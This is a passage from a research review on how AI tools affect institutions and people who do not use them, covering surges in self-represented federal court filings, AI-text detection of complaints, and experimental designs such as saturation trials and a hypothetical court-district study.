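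Schmitz and colleagues make no causal claim, and their data wouldn't support one. Only 25 of the 84 cases have figures for volume over time, and some of the surges began before ChatGPT's release. They argue that so many officials and outside sources are unlikely to have all wrongly blamed AI independently. But a case needed a statement blaming AI to enter the dataset, so the agreement among the cases partly reflects how they were chosen. An agency with a backlog may also prefer to blame chatbots rather than its own management. The 84 cases out of 2,288 also don't show that AI is straining about 4% of services, because the search was not a representative sample and many affected agencies may have made no public statement.

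To help governments judge which services are most exposed, Schmitz and colleagues propose a risk matrix with 13 factors. Five concern the likelihood of flooding:

- how capable AI agents are
- how many people can use them
- how easily an agent can deal with the service's website
- how much effort a request used to take
- how much a successful applicant stands to gain

The other eight concern severity and include the agency's ability to handle a surge, its legal duty to process each request, and whether its budget assumes that many eligible people won't apply. A small-claims court scores badly on several of these, since a claim can be worth a significant amount of money, used to take effort to write, and must be acted on by the court. Tax returns are also complex and can be lucrative, but their number is limited because each person can file only one a year. The researchers built the matrix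 from theory, past surges, and their own cases, and nobody has yet tested whether it predicts which services get into trouble.

The strain so far is moderate. Schmitz and colleagues found overworked staff, requests for bigger budgets and calls to relax legal duties to respond, but less disruption than some earlier mass comment campaigns caused. TechRadar's *Everyone's got a free lawyer* describes a similar situation in Britain, where public bodies are getting more and longer complaints without extra money to deal with them.

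### Self-represented litigants in US federal courts

US federal courts publish enough data to measure both the number of cases and the activity within each one. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) analysed more than 4.5 million civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. From 2005 to 2022, about 11% of cases had at least one party without a lawyer. The share rose to 14.5% in fiscal year 2024 and 16.8% in 2025. The number of such cases averaged 23,210 a year before 2023 and reached 41,490 in 2025.

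Nearly all of the growth came from people who were suing. Cases with a self-represented plaintiff roughly doubled, from an average of 19,705 a year in 2015–2022 to 39,167 in 2025, while cases with only a self-represented defendant fell from 4,650 to 3,896.

Each case also generated more work. Shah and Levy counted docket entries, which are the motions, orders, hearing dates and other items a court records during a case. By the second quarter of 2025, self-represented cases were producing 158% more entries per court in their first 180 days than before AI. Entries per case had risen by 38%, from 16.9 to 23.3. Together, these figures imply that courts had about 87% more self-represented cases. Cases in which everyone had a lawyer also had 23% more entries each, possibly because lawyers are using AI too. Docket entries are a rough measure of work, though, because a one-line scheduling notice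 counts as much as a 50-page motion.

Cases still took no longer. The share of self-represented cases that ended within 180 days stayed within its pre-pandemic range, and cases with lawyers showed the same general pattern. Total civil filings in 2025 were 14.4% above their earlier average, an increase that would have pushed the office in the queue example past its capacity. Federal courts must therefore have had more spare capacity than that office or found ways to spend less time on each filing. Delays may also come later, since a case filed in mid-2025 had been open for only about six months when the data end.

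### Did AI cause the rise?

Shah and Levy say their study can only be descriptive. Everyone with an internet connection got access to chatbots at about the same time, so they could only compare with the past. They conclude that the rise is hard to explain without AI, but do not claim to have measured AI's effect.

Two other studies confirm the increase. *The New Pro Se* (2026) reports that the share of federal civil filings by self-represented ("pro se") plaintiffs rose from 11.33% to 16.94%, and that the rise persists after adjustments for earlier trends and other factors. Their average quarterly filings rose by 2,271, while filings by plaintiffs with lawyers fell by 1,017. So most of the growth probably came from people who would not otherwise have sued. However, the totals could understate how many plaintiffs switched away from lawyers, because new clients may have replaced some of them.

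*AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) compares types of lawsuit. The share of plaintiffs without a lawyer rose by 2.5 percentage points in contract cases and by 0.5 points in intellectual property cases. In Social Security appeals, where representatives with capped fees handle most claims, the share fell from 6.4% to 4.0%. This is what we would expect if people turn to chatbots mainly when they can't get affordable help from a person.

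Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that Shah and Levy's data can't show that AI caused the increase in self-represented filings, and that they ignored older causes, such as the economy. A critic quoted in MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* points to rising consumer debt and defaults, and notes that these filings also grew by nearly 13% between 2007 and 2013, long before chatbots.

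The economy may well have contributed to the rise in self-represented cases, but it is unlikely to explain most of it. The number of these cases in 2025 was 79% above its earlier average, a far larger increase than the one around the Great Recession. Financial distress should also have left more people facing lawsuits without a lawyer, yet the number of self-represented defendants fell.

Shah and Levy's comparison of "simple" and "complex" case types is weaker evidence than it looks. Many people already represented themselves in the simple types, such as civil rights, while few did in the complex types, such as patents. The share of self-represented cases rose sharply in the simple group and barely changed in the complex group, as Shah and Levy expected if AI mainly helps with drafting. But their docket figures imply that the number of self-represented cases grew by about 88% in the simple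 group and 80% in the complex group, so much of the contrast in shares comes from the complex group's low starting point. The change in entries per case is better evidence, since it was 48% in the simple group and only 1% in the complex group.

Attributing changes to AI is even harder in state courts, which handle over 90% of American civil litigation. Civil cases there rose from 11.3 million in 2022 to 12.5 million in 2023, mainly because of contract disputes, according to National Center for State Courts data in Law360's *More AI-Generated Filings Could Be Coming To State Courts*. A researcher at the centre said court administrators don't know whether AI was responsible. The increase may have come too early to attribute to AI, because the self-represented share in federal courts did not start to rise until the 2024 fiscal year.

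A trial that introduced an AI legal-help tool in some court districts before others could measure the effect more directly.

### What an AI detector can establish

Shah and Levy also ran a commercial AI detector, Pangram, on 200 complaints from each year between 2019 and 2026. It flagged only one of the 800 complaints from before 2023, then 1% in 2023, 3.5% in 2024, 10.5% in 2025 and 18% in early 2026. The older complaints show that the detector rarely mistook human legal writing for AI, but not how much AI-written legal text it missed. The sample also contained too few self-represented cases because it came from an archive that depends on uploads, mostly by lawyers, journalists and researchers, so the true share may well be higher than 18%.

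In a Stanford study published in November 2026, an AI-text detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same 2026 complaints from Santa Clara County, California, depending on its settings, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*. Legal writing is difficult for these programs because it has a narrow vocabulary and repeats standard passages, whether a person or an AI writes it.

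To choose between such results, the researchers needed documents that they knew involved AI. They found them in legal researcher Damien Charlotin's database of cases where judges identified fictitious citations. OPB's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026) reported that the database had more than 1,200 entries by April 2026. The Stanford team combined nearly 1,000 filings with fictitious citations and a set of controls to make a test collection called PhantomDocket. Their calibration method, ScoreMix, estimates the share of new filings that are more like those with invented citations than like filings from before ChatGPT.

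A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows why calibration helps. Suppose a strict setting flags 4% of the old filings, 80% of the known AI filings and 30% of this year's complaints. If p is the share of this year's complaints that resemble the AI filings, then

0.80p + 0.04(1 − p) = 0.30

and p is 34%. Now suppose a looser setting flags 40% of the old filings, 98% of the AI filings and 60% of this year's complaints. The same equation with these numbers again gives 34%. The two settings produce very different raw figures, but the known documents reveal how far each one is off.

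A Stanford study found signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the Santa Clara complaints it examined from 2026, up from almost none in 2022. The study excluded debt collection cases, according to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers*. Among people without lawyers, the share rose from 19% in 2024 to 72% in 2026, according to Focal News' *Stanford Study Finds AI Use in Bay Area Civil Lawsuits Surged* (2026). Among lawyers, the share was about a third.

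The Stanford team calls its estimates conservative. The known AI filings come from people careless enough to cite invented cases, and a chatbot's draft that someone has edited thoroughly may look less like those filings. The estimates could also be too high if people who don't use AI have begun to write more like it.

Even a perfect detector of AI-written text would not show how many cases AI had caused. Most lawyers who drafted a complaint with AI would presumably have filed it anyway, as would some people without lawyers. In those cases, AI might change the length of the complaint but not the number of complaints filed. Someone who learned from a chatbot that they had a valid claim, and then wrote the complaint without AI, would add a case that the detector would miss.

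### Claims that people used to abandon

A low caseload can be a sign that people with good claims have given up. Schmitz and colleagues mention a Boston app for requesting city services that increased reports by 33%. The extra reports made more work for the city, but it also learned about problems that residents would otherwise have put up with. Guy and Tomlinson (2026), in *Rising Caseloads in Judicial Review*, make a similar point about British courts, tribunals and ombudsmen, where a rise in cases may mean that more people can get a hearing.

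If AI brings 4.5 more cases a week to the office that already receives 90, and 3 of them are valid, then three more people a week get something they are owed. Everyone's case also takes 0.08 weeks longer, or about three working hours, which is an 82% increase in completion time. Most people would accept that delay to help the three people. They could judge differently if the office received 15% more cases and the backlog kept growing, because people with valid claims would then wait longer and longer too.

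There is little sign that AI has brought a flood of weak cases to the federal courts. Shah and Levy compared the outcomes of self-represented cases that ended within 180 days. Judges dismissed about 60% before AI and 63% afterwards, while settlements rose from about 20% to 23%. Quarterly settlements grew from roughly 390 to more than 900, so hundreds more people probably got something from suing. Dismissals also grew, from about 1,200 to more than 2,500. Outright wins stayed below 1%.

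These shares don't prove that the cases were equally strong. AI could have drawn in weaker claims while making them look better on paper, and a defendant may settle a poor claim because fighting it would cost more. *The Surge of Pro Se Plaintiffs* (Colbert, 2026) describes longer complaints and more motions that looked professional but were legally unsound. Someone has to pay lawyers to answer these filings. Colbert worked at a Minneapolis firm that represents defendants, so this is one person's experience from one side, but it fits the rise in docket entries.

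Georgetown Law also objects to describing self-represented people as a burden, since AI may be the only legal help they can afford. This is a fair reason not to treat a rise in filings as harm in itself, but it's still necessary to find out how long people wait and whether judges still have time to read their filings.

Valid claims can strain an agency as much as invalid ones. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions bases its benefit budgets on how many eligible people have claimed in the past, according to Schmitz and colleagues. If AI helped the eligible people who don't usually claim to apply, the department could run short of money even if every claim were valid.

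Chatbots can also reduce the number of submissions by telling people they have no case. Research by the Legal Ombudsman, which handles complaints about lawyers in England and Wales, found that AI was more likely to lead consumers not to complain than to complain (Rose, 2026, in *LeO*). A study that looked only at submissions would miss people who didn't submit anything because of a chatbot's answer, some of whom may have had a valid complaint.

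### Who pays for each response

Governments had explicitly responded to AI-driven demand in 56% of the cases Schmitz and colleagues collected. They introduced AI tools in 21 cases, made it harder to submit a request in 14, and made small changes to the service in 13.

| Response | What it mainly reduces | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fees | The number of requests | People with little money, including those with valid claims |
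| Identity checks and limits per person | Repeated and fake requests | People without the right documents or good internet access |
| Redesigned forms and procedures | The time each request takes | The agency, which has to pay long before it benefits |
| AI processing | Staff time | Taxpayers, and applicants whose cases the AI gets wrong |

Fees are quick to introduce, and Australia has considered bringing them back for freedom-of-information requests. AI has removed much of the effort that used to deter people from filing, and a fee deters them with money instead. This favours a rich person with a weak claim over a poor person with a strong one. Fees also don't make anyone write less. US federal courts already charge $405 to file a civil case, about twice the median state fee, and this did not prevent the surge in self-represented cases, although courts can waive the fee for people who can't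 pay.

An agency could instead charge only people whose claims fail. If the charge is $50, someone with a 90% chance of success would pay $5 on average, and someone with a 10% chance would pay $45. This deters weak claims more than strong ones, but only if people can judge their chances. A cautious person who can't afford to lose $50 may still give up a good claim.

Courts already punish some careless filings. OPB reported that a federal court ordered a lawyer in Oregon to pay $109,700 in sanctions and costs over AI-generated errors. The threat of sanctions has not stopped the problem. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) found more than 1,000 filings with fabricated citations, and the number was growing each year.

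Identity checks work best against one person or company sending hundreds of requests, and would do little in a court where most new plaintiffs are suing for the first time. A well-designed form could help more by collecting the facts the agency needs and limiting the length of answers. But such changes often require new laws and cooperation between agencies, and can take years. Schmitz and colleagues therefore worry that agencies will wait for a surge and then turn to fees because nothing else is fast enough. They recommend identifying the most exposed services now and settling in advance which responses are legal. They expect fees and similar barriers to contain most surges, mainly because such measures worked in the past, but they did not measure how well the responses in their own dataset had worked.

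Courts and agencies could use AI to process more submissions without turning anyone away, but checking text can be harder than producing it. Liu and colleagues planted citation errors in 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs and tested whether AI models could find them. GPT-5, a model from 2025, caught 84.4% of the errors when it could search for sources. Its overall score of 55.0%, which reflects both errors caught and false alarms, implies that only about 41% of its warnings were correct. It took an average of 15.3 steps per excerpt. Newer models should do better, but they may still lack access to commercial legal databases, as do many people without lawyers.

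Federal courts have few other ways to expand, because only Congress can add judges. Shah and Levy report that current guidance forbids federal judges to draft opinions with AI. *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge* (Saxena, 2026) reports that over 60% have nevertheless used AI at least once for some purpose. Shah and Levy suggest relaxing the rule or sending simple cases to magistrate judges or lower courts, though the second option would move some of the work to courts that may already be overloaded. AI has also made appeals easier to write, so letting it draft decisions would save less time than it seems to if more people appealed them.

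## What the cases share and what each research design can show

In each of the seven cases, comparing users with non-users would miss an effect on a market, a firm or an agency. The two public programmes have separate rows in the table because they used different research designs.

| Case | What a user-level study would report | Institutional outcome | Effect on others | Design | Strength of the causal evidence |
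|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job counselling in France | More participants in stable jobs | Total number of people in stable jobs | Probably negative | Saturation experiment | Moderate, and better for weak labour markets |
| AI cover letters on Freelancer.com | More callbacks for users | How well employers can pick out able workers | Negative | Comparisons of changes over time, and a structural model | Moderate for callbacks and the weaker signal, weak for who gets hired |
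| Cash transfers in Kenya | Higher spending by recipients, no gain for local firms | Local GDP and prices | Positive | Random saturation, with distance as the measure of exposure | Strong that others gained, weak on the size of the multiplier |
| AI assistants in offices | Less time on email | A team's total hours and corrections | Unknown | Random licences for individuals, and payroll comparisons | Strong for users' email, very weak for colleagues |
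| Pricing software at German petrol stations | No change in margins for a lone adopter | Local fuel prices | Negative for drivers | Comparison of markets, with headquarters' decisions as an instrument | Moderate |
| Payment smartcards in India | A small gain in pay from public work | Private wages and employment | Positive for workers, negative for landowners | Random order of subdistricts | Strong |
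| Contract teachers in Kenya | Higher test scores under a charity | The contract that a government provides nationally | Unclear | Random assignment of schools to two managers | Moderate for the managers, weak for the union's role |
| AI-written court filings | A faster, better complaint | The court's workload and waiting times | More work for courts, unclear for other litigants | Before-and-after comparisons | Strong that filings rose, weak on how much AI contributed |

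The strongest evidence comes from development economics, where researchers could influence which areas got a programme. In the four cases on AI and pricing software, nobody has deliberately varied how many people in a real market or workplace have the tool and then measured what happened to those without it. This is the main reason the evidence on AI is weaker, but the effects could still be large.

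### Six mechanisms

The simplest way a tool affects people who don't use it is through competition for a fixed number of places. One person gets a job or a callback that another would have had, as probably happened to job seekers in France. The people who lose out can also be users, like the Danish job seekers who crowded into the same occupations. A study of this mechanism should count all the jobs filled in the market as well as each group's share.

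Losing a signal does harm even when the number of places can grow. Employers on Freelancer.com could hire as many people as before and still choose worse workers, so a researcher has to measure how well the people hired do the work.

Congestion arises when people share something with limited capacity, such as a judge's time or a colleague's attention. Everyone may wait longer or get a more careless answer, even if nobody loses a place. The harm grows steeply as spare capacity runs out, so the harm measured in a quiet court is a poor guide to the harm in a busy one.

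Prices and wages adjust when enough people change what they buy or what work they will accept. These changes can help or harm people who have never heard of the programme. How much prices rise depends on whether businesses have idle capacity, as the Kenyan shops did.

Strategic response matters most where a few competitors watch one another, as German petrol stations do. The effect can then stay at zero until the last competitor adopts the technology. Sellers also respond strategically when they rewrite their contracts to suit AI shopping agents.

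Institutional reaction changes the rules. A court introduces a fee, an employer replaces letters with a test, or a union wins permanent jobs for contract teachers. A single decision can apply to a whole country, and if people expect the programme to grow, the decision can come before it does.

One tool can set off several of these mechanisms in turn. An AI letter writer can first cause rivalry and later cause lost signals and congestion, so a trial's results depend partly on when it takes place.

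### Too high or too low

Comparing users with non-users gives the direct effect, which is the first of the three terms in the full-adoption effect. The direct effect overstates the full-adoption effect if the other two terms add up to a loss, as they probably did in France, and understates it if they add up to a gain, as they did for workers in India.

A comparison can also miss a gain. *Towards Reliable Social A/B Testing* (2026) reports two parallel experiments with the same sharing strategy on a social platform. The effect on how many users stayed active was hard to distinguish from noise when the platform randomised individual users, but there was a statistically significant gain when it randomised clusters of users. The paper attributes the difference to spillovers that masked the gain in the user-level experiment.

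Knowing how non-users fared isn't enough to tell whether an evaluation overstates or understates a tool's benefit. The Danish control group lost nothing as online job advice spread, yet a small trial would have exaggerated the benefit of a national launch. For office assistants, even the direction of the error is unknown. Evaluators therefore can't correct for spillovers by subtracting a standard percentage from every result.

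### Five designs compared

| Design | Effect it recovers | Main assumption | Data it needs | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturation experiment | Direct effect and spillover at each share tested | Groups don't affect one another | Results for users and non-users in many groups, some without the tool | There are few groups, or a reaction reaches all of them |
| Area-level randomisation | Full-adoption effect for an area of that size | Areas don't affect one another | Totals or representative samples for each area | Researchers need to know who gained and who lost from whom |
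| Staggered rollout | Effect of getting the tool earlier | Early and late areas would otherwise have changed alike | Start dates and repeated measurements | Everyone gets the tool at once, or reacts before it arrives |
| Structural model | Predicted results under conditions nobody has tried | The equations describe how people choose | Detailed records of choices and prices | People respond in ways the equations leave out |
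| Simulation | Results for artificial people, firms or agencies | They behave like real ones | Rules of behaviour, and field data to check them | No field data exist for a check |

Of the five designs, only a saturation experiment can separate the direct effect from the spillover without a model of behaviour or an assumption about trends. *Evaluating Local Policies in Centralized Markets* (Arkhangelsky and Rutgers, 2025) notes that such an experiment can be expensive, that areas may differ so much that the results are hard to interpret, and that a small number of areas gives little statistical power. Even 235 French labour markets were too few to estimate the loss to untreated job seekers precisely.

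*Randomization Tests in Randomized Saturation Designs* (Liu, 2026) offers tests that remain valid in small samples. One tests whether the spillover is zero for every untreated person, and another tests whether it stays below a limit the researcher sets in advance. If a court could tolerate two extra days of waiting, the researcher could set the limit at two days, and a rejection would show that the tool had delayed at least some people by more than that. Failing to reject would not prove that everybody was within the limit, and with few groups the test could easily miss a real effect.

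Some markets, such as shopping platforms, don't divide into separate groups because each buyer deals with many sellers. *Multiple Randomization Designs* (2021) proposes randomising pairs of buyers and sellers instead. A shopper could then have an AI agent when dealing with some sellers but not others, and the share of shoppers with agents could vary from seller to seller. Comparing sellers would show how they respond when many of their customers have agents, including whether real sellers complicate their contracts as the simulated ones did.

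For a yes-or-no decision about a whole area, randomising entire areas is often better than varying saturation, because it puts every area at 0% or 100% and uses none of the sample on the levels in between.

A staggered rollout in random order, like the one in India, is an area-level experiment that ends when the last area gets the programme. Without a random order, the choice of comparison can hide an effect completely. Suppose a chatbot adds 10 days to the average case in a court's first year with it, and 20 days by the second. Court A gets the chatbot in year 1 and court B in year 2. Between those years, delays grow by 10 days in both courts. A researcher who subtracts A's change from B's will find no effect, because the chatbot was still lengthening A's delays. Comparing B with a court that doesn't have the chatbot yet avoids this problem.

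With AI there may be no such court, because companies tend to release a chatbot to everyone on the same day. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that small experiments miss effects on whole populations, and suggests using differences in policy and in model versions. Policy differences look more promising for studying effects on institutions, because one school district may ban a chatbot that its neighbour allows, while a new version usually reaches both.

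Online platforms can also switch a feature on and off for a whole market and compare the periods. This works only if the effects stop when the feature is switched off. Li describes users and models adapting to each other as a spillover over time, in which behaviour in one period depends on what happened earlier. The Chinese hospital trial contains a possible example. Chen and colleagues found no lasting change in doctors' habits, but patients who had been offered the chatbot were still 1.6 percentage points more likely to get a diagnostic test in the months afterwards. They call this evidence only suggestive. In an on-and-off design, some of these patients would count as untreated.

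Structural models and simulations can cover a longer period than any trial, but with less certainty. In the mathematical model of *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (2026), AI first raises social welfare and later pushes it below its starting point, partly because people who use AI where it helps go on to use it out of habit where it does harm. A trial lasting a few months would detect only the early gain. But the later loss follows from the model's assumptions, and someone would have to measure how strong such habits are before treating that loss as a forecast.

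In the title of a 2026 review cited in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), Larooij and Törnberg call validation the central challenge for social simulations with language models. Arkhangelsky and Rutgers suggest that before anyone trusts a structural model's prediction about a large change, the model should reproduce the effects of small changes that researchers can estimate from data. This check would also be useful for simulations.

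### Adding the market's rules to an ordinary trial

Arkhangelsky and Rutgers also show how to measure some spillovers without varying saturation. Their method applies to markets where a known rule allocates scarce places, such as school admissions. It combines an individual-level trial with an estimate of what a place is worth to the person who only just gets one.

Suppose 1,000 pupils apply to a school with 200 places, which go to the highest scorers on an entrance test. Researchers give an AI tutor to 100 applicants chosen at random, and 29% of them get a place, compared with 19% of the other 900. All 1,000 pupils later take the same final exam, and those who had the tutor score 1 point more on average.

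An ordinary trial would show a gain of 1 point. But the pupils with the tutor raised the score needed for admission by doing better on the entrance test, and the comparison doesn't measure that effect. The researchers can correct for this effect in three steps.

1. They measure how much the tutor raises a pupil's chance of a place, which is 10 percentage points.
2. They compare the final exam scores of pupils just above and just below the admission cutoff. These pupils had almost the same ability, but only those above it attended the school. Suppose they score 6 points more.
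3. They subtract the cost to displaced pupils from the tutor's measured benefit: 1 − 0.10 × 6 = 0.4 points.

To see why this works, suppose 10 more pupils get the tutor. Together they gain 10 points on the final exam and take one extra place. The cutoff rises slightly, and one pupil who would have just got in loses the place and 6 points with it. The net gain is 4 points, or 0.4 per added tutor. If a place at the cutoff were worth 10 points, the net gain would be zero, and if it were worth 12, adding tutors would lower the average exam score.

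Arkhangelsky and Rutgers call the corrected result the equilibrium-adjusted outcome. In this example it is

Ψ = Y − τA

where Y is the pupil's exam score, A is 1 for a pupil who gets a place and 0 otherwise, and τ is the value of a place at the cutoff. Researchers calculate Ψ for every pupil and then compare the two groups as in any other trial.

With more than one school, displacement can form a chain. Suppose half of the pupils who just miss the first school go to a second school, which is also full, and lose 2 points. The other half go to an ordinary school and lose 5. The average loss at the first school's cutoff is then 3.5 points. But each pupil who moves to the second school displaces someone there, who loses 4 points. The average total loss to other pupils when someone takes a place at the first school is therefore 3.5 + 0.5 × 4 = 5.5 points. Researchers need to know the pupils' preferences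 and the value of a place at both cutoffs to calculate this total.

The main limitation is that the result holds only for a small increase in the number of users. If all 1,000 pupils had the tutor, the cutoff would be much higher. Pupils near the new cutoff might benefit more or less from the school than those near the current one, and the trial can't show how much they would benefit. If the school fills its places by lottery, researchers can compare winners with losers to estimate the benefit for applicants of every kind.

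The method also assumes that pupils affect one another only through the cutoff. It would miss changes in lesson quality caused by a different intake, or tips that pupils with the tutor passed on to their friends. The school must also keep the same admission rule. If it had admitted pupils based on their essays and stopped doing so because of AI, the calculation would no longer apply. The method wouldn't work on Freelancer.com, because researchers don't know the criteria each employer uses to hire.

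Arkhangelsky and Rutgers prove what researchers could learn from complete data, but don't address how to estimate it from a limited sample. For now, the method is most useful for deciding whether to slightly expand an existing programme in a market whose rules are public.

*Treatment Effects in Market Equilibrium* (2021) applies a similar method to markets where people affect one another through prices. Researchers run an individual-level trial and make small random changes to the prices people face. The trial shows how the tool changes demand, and the price changes show how far the market price would have to move in response and how that would affect everyone. The estimate of the indirect effect is less precise than that of the direct effect, partly because the price changes have to be small enough not to disturb the market.

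### Proposals to widen AI evaluation

Researchers have also proposed broader kinds of AI evaluation. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) calls for tests of what happens when people use AI in real settings. *CIRCLE* (Schwartz, Westling and colleagues, 2027) sets out six stages for such an evaluation, from asking the people concerned what matters to them to monitoring the tool after launch. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026) describes FRAME, a forum based at Virginia State University that is building shared facilities for these tests. The *Generative AI Evaluation Playbook* (Center for Global Development, 2026) covers AI tools in low- and middle-income countries.

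| Proposal | Does it sample non-users? | Does it record institutional outcomes? | Does it vary saturation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Reality Check* | It consults them, but its field tests observe users | It names them as a goal but has no specific way to measure them | No |
| CIRCLE | Yes | Partly, by monitoring schools and districts | No |
| FRAME | It records when participants choose not to use a tool | It infers them from what participants do | No |
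| Center for Global Development's levels | Yes, as a comparison group | Mostly no | No |

*Reality Check* divides effects into three orders. First-order effects are a system's immediate outputs, second-order effects are the longer-term results of using it, and third-order effects are broader changes in society. This division is useful for looking beyond outputs, but it doesn't separate effects on users from effects on others. A user's gradual loss of skill and a rival's loss of a job could both be second-order effects, but a study of users would show only the loss of skill.

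The field tests in *Reality Check* would have hundreds or thousands of people use an AI system over several sessions, with random assignment. Unlike a benchmark, these tests could show how people's habits change. But even a large sample of users leaves out other people the system may affect, such as employers and court clerks. Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that feedback from thousands of people doesn't automatically support conclusions about the workforce or the economy. They and the UK Government's *Guidance on the impact evaluation of AI interventions* (2024) both recommend starting with a theory of change, an account of how a tool is supposed to produce its results. That account would be a natural place to list the people and institutions that a tool might affect even though they didn't choose it.

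*CIRCLE* comes closest to measuring spillovers. It recommends recruiting extra people who don't use AI and giving their responses more weight in the analysis, but weighting only makes a sample more representative. Suppose that in a school where most pupils have a chatbot, teachers without one spend five hours a week checking pupils' work for AI. To find out how much of that time is due to the chatbot, researchers need to compare these teachers with similar ones in schools where few or no pupils have it. *CIRCLE* already provides for comparison groups and for monitoring whole schools and districts, so varying the share of users between schools would be a modest addition. Chowdhury, who worked on both proposals, argues in *Evaluating Generative AI Through Quasi-Experimental Design* for studying large-scale effects with the methods social scientists use to study policy changes. These could help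 where schools have already adopted AI at different times.

FRAME plans to have large panels of remote participants do realistic tasks with commercial AI systems, while scripted chatbots run through the same tasks. It will turn the results into six families of indicators, including rework, value to organisations and effects on society. Schwartz and Waters want to help managers find out whether a tool saves staff time or creates rework, and who takes on new risks. Panel members can report the time they spend correcting AI output, but not the time a colleague would spend on the finished work, because nobody on the panel has the job of receiving it. FRAME could partly address this by giving one participant's output to another and timing them both, but it would still need workplace data to measure what happens when a whole department adopts a tool.

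The Center for Global Development's four levels of evaluation cover whether an AI system works as intended, whether people keep using it, whether it changes what they think and do, and whether it improves outcomes such as health, learning or income. Level 4 evaluations usually compare people who have the product with people who don't. *An AI Evaluation Framework for the Development Sector* uses the example of Letrus, a Brazilian platform that gives students AI feedback on their essays. Students with Letrus scored higher on national writing tests, and the state that ran the trial then expanded the platform to all its schools. Every student can benefit from writing better, but if universities also use the scores to choose among applicants, any places the Letrus students gained would come partly from other applicants.

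Like the May 2026 guidelines for AI trials, the playbook treats spillovers as contamination to be limited, which it does by randomising whole schools or villages. This would bring an evaluation's estimate closer to the effect of full adoption only if the villages didn't share a market.

FarmerChat gives about 1.6 million farmers in six countries advice on matters such as which crops to plant, and Level 4 trials are under way, according to the Center for Global Development's *Continuous Improvement Through Evaluation*. If many farmers near one market switch to the same crop, its price could fall for all of them, including those without the app. Comparing farmers in the same village, or villages that sell at the same market, would miss this price drop. An evaluation could detect it by varying the share of farmers with FarmerChat across markets and recording crop prices in each.

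## A worked design for testing an AI legal-help tool across court districts

A court system could run the same kind of experiment with an AI legal-help tool. This hypothetical trial covers 120 state court districts that hear evictions, deposit disputes and small debt claims. People can use the tool to check whether they have a case, and it drafts their claim or defence and files it with the court electronically.

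The design initially assumes that nobody in these districts has any other AI tool, and that everyone with access to the tool being tested uses it when they have a dispute. Neither assumption is realistic, and people's access to other AI tools is the biggest obstacle to a trial like this.

### Choosing the people and the districts

The trial should start from households, before anyone has decided whether to sue, because the tool changes who files. People who file are the easiest to study, since the court has their names, but their success rate can fall even when the tool helps more tenants. Suppose 100 tenants in a district are owed a deposit. Without the tool, the 10 best-prepared tenants sue and 8 of them win. With it, 30 sue and 18 win. The success rate among people who file falls from 80% to 60%, although 10 more tenants get their money back.

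In 60 districts chosen at random, no household gets the tool. In the other 60, a random 80% of households get it, and users have to enter an address to log in. The 20% left out show what happens to people without the tool when most of their neighbours have it.

A lower saturation would leave more non-users to study, but the court's workload depends on how many people use the tool. If effects grow in proportion to use, 50% saturation produces an effect five eighths as large as 80% saturation does, and the trial would need about 2.6 times as many districts to detect it.

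If we only wanted to measure the effect of full adoption, the simplest choice would be 100%. *Experimentation for Homogeneous Policy Change* (Offer-Westort and Dimmery, 2021) shows that mixing treatments within groups can still reduce the typical error, because the gain in precision can outweigh the added bias. This helps in the paper's example, Facebook's video player, where every video supplies a separate measurement, but it doesn't help measure a court's backlog, because each court has only one.

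The researchers would also interview about 100 people per district who had a recent dispute. *One in six people with a legal problem turning to AI* (2026), a survey by the British legal charity JUSTICE and the Administrative Fairness Lab, found that 1,428 of 3,287 people had been in a legal dispute in the previous two years. At that rate, the researchers would have to contact about 230 people per district, or 27,600 in all. They should ask about events, such as a landlord keeping a deposit, rather than about "legal problems", because the tool may teach people to see a problem as a legal one.

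### What to measure

| Group | Main outcomes | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Households with access | Money recovered or homes kept, hours spent on the dispute | Households in districts without the tool |
| Households without access in the same districts | The same outcomes, and how long they waited | Households in districts without the tool |
| Landlords, lenders and other opponents | Legal costs, payments made to end weak cases | Opponents in districts without the tool |
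| The court | Filings, time to decision, share of valid claims upheld | Courts in districts without the tool |

The researchers need a separate sample of opponents, which they could draw from landlord registers and lists of licensed lenders. They should draw it before anyone sues, as with tenants, because the tool affects who gets sued.

Averaging time to decision over finished cases alone can make a slower court look faster. *The New Pro Se* acknowledges that its results on case outcomes come only from finished cases, while many recent ones are still pending. Suppose that before the tool arrived, half of a court's cases took 3 months and the other half took 9, and that afterward the slower half take 15. One year after filing, the average for finished cases would be 3 months instead of 6, because the slow cases would still be pending. The trial should instead count the share of all filed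 cases that the court decides within, say, 180 days and one year.

To measure the share of valid claims upheld, someone other than the judge has to decide which claims are valid. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) provides a model for this. The researchers audited 188 debt cases in which the Superior Court of Los Angeles had granted a default judgment, a ruling against someone who didn't respond. In 4% of the cases, they found defects serious enough that the court should not have granted the judgment.

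Such errors are rare, so the trial would need a large audit. An audit of 50 cases from each of the 120 districts, or 6,000 in total, could detect a rise in serious errors from 4% to about 5.4%, but only if errors don't cluster in particular courts. AI could reduce the cost of the audit. Worledge and colleagues gave 66 law students an assistant that checks cases against legal requirements and cites the relevant documents. For requirements that took a lot of searching, it cut errors by up to 62% and time by up to 34%. The auditors would have to use the assistant for every district, without knowing which districts had the legal-help tool.

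The tool will also lead people to file valid claims they used to abandon, some with poor paperwork. Judges might then uphold a smaller share of valid claims but a larger number of them, so the trial should also report the number of valid claims upheld per 1,000 households.

### How many districts to leave without the tool

*Optimal Design of Experiments in the Presence of Interference* (Baird, Bohren and colleagues, 2017) works out how precisely a saturation experiment can estimate each effect. Comparing a group of places without the programme with a group at one intermediate saturation is enough to detect a spillover. Using several saturations also shows how the spillover grows, but it makes the estimate of the average effect less precise.

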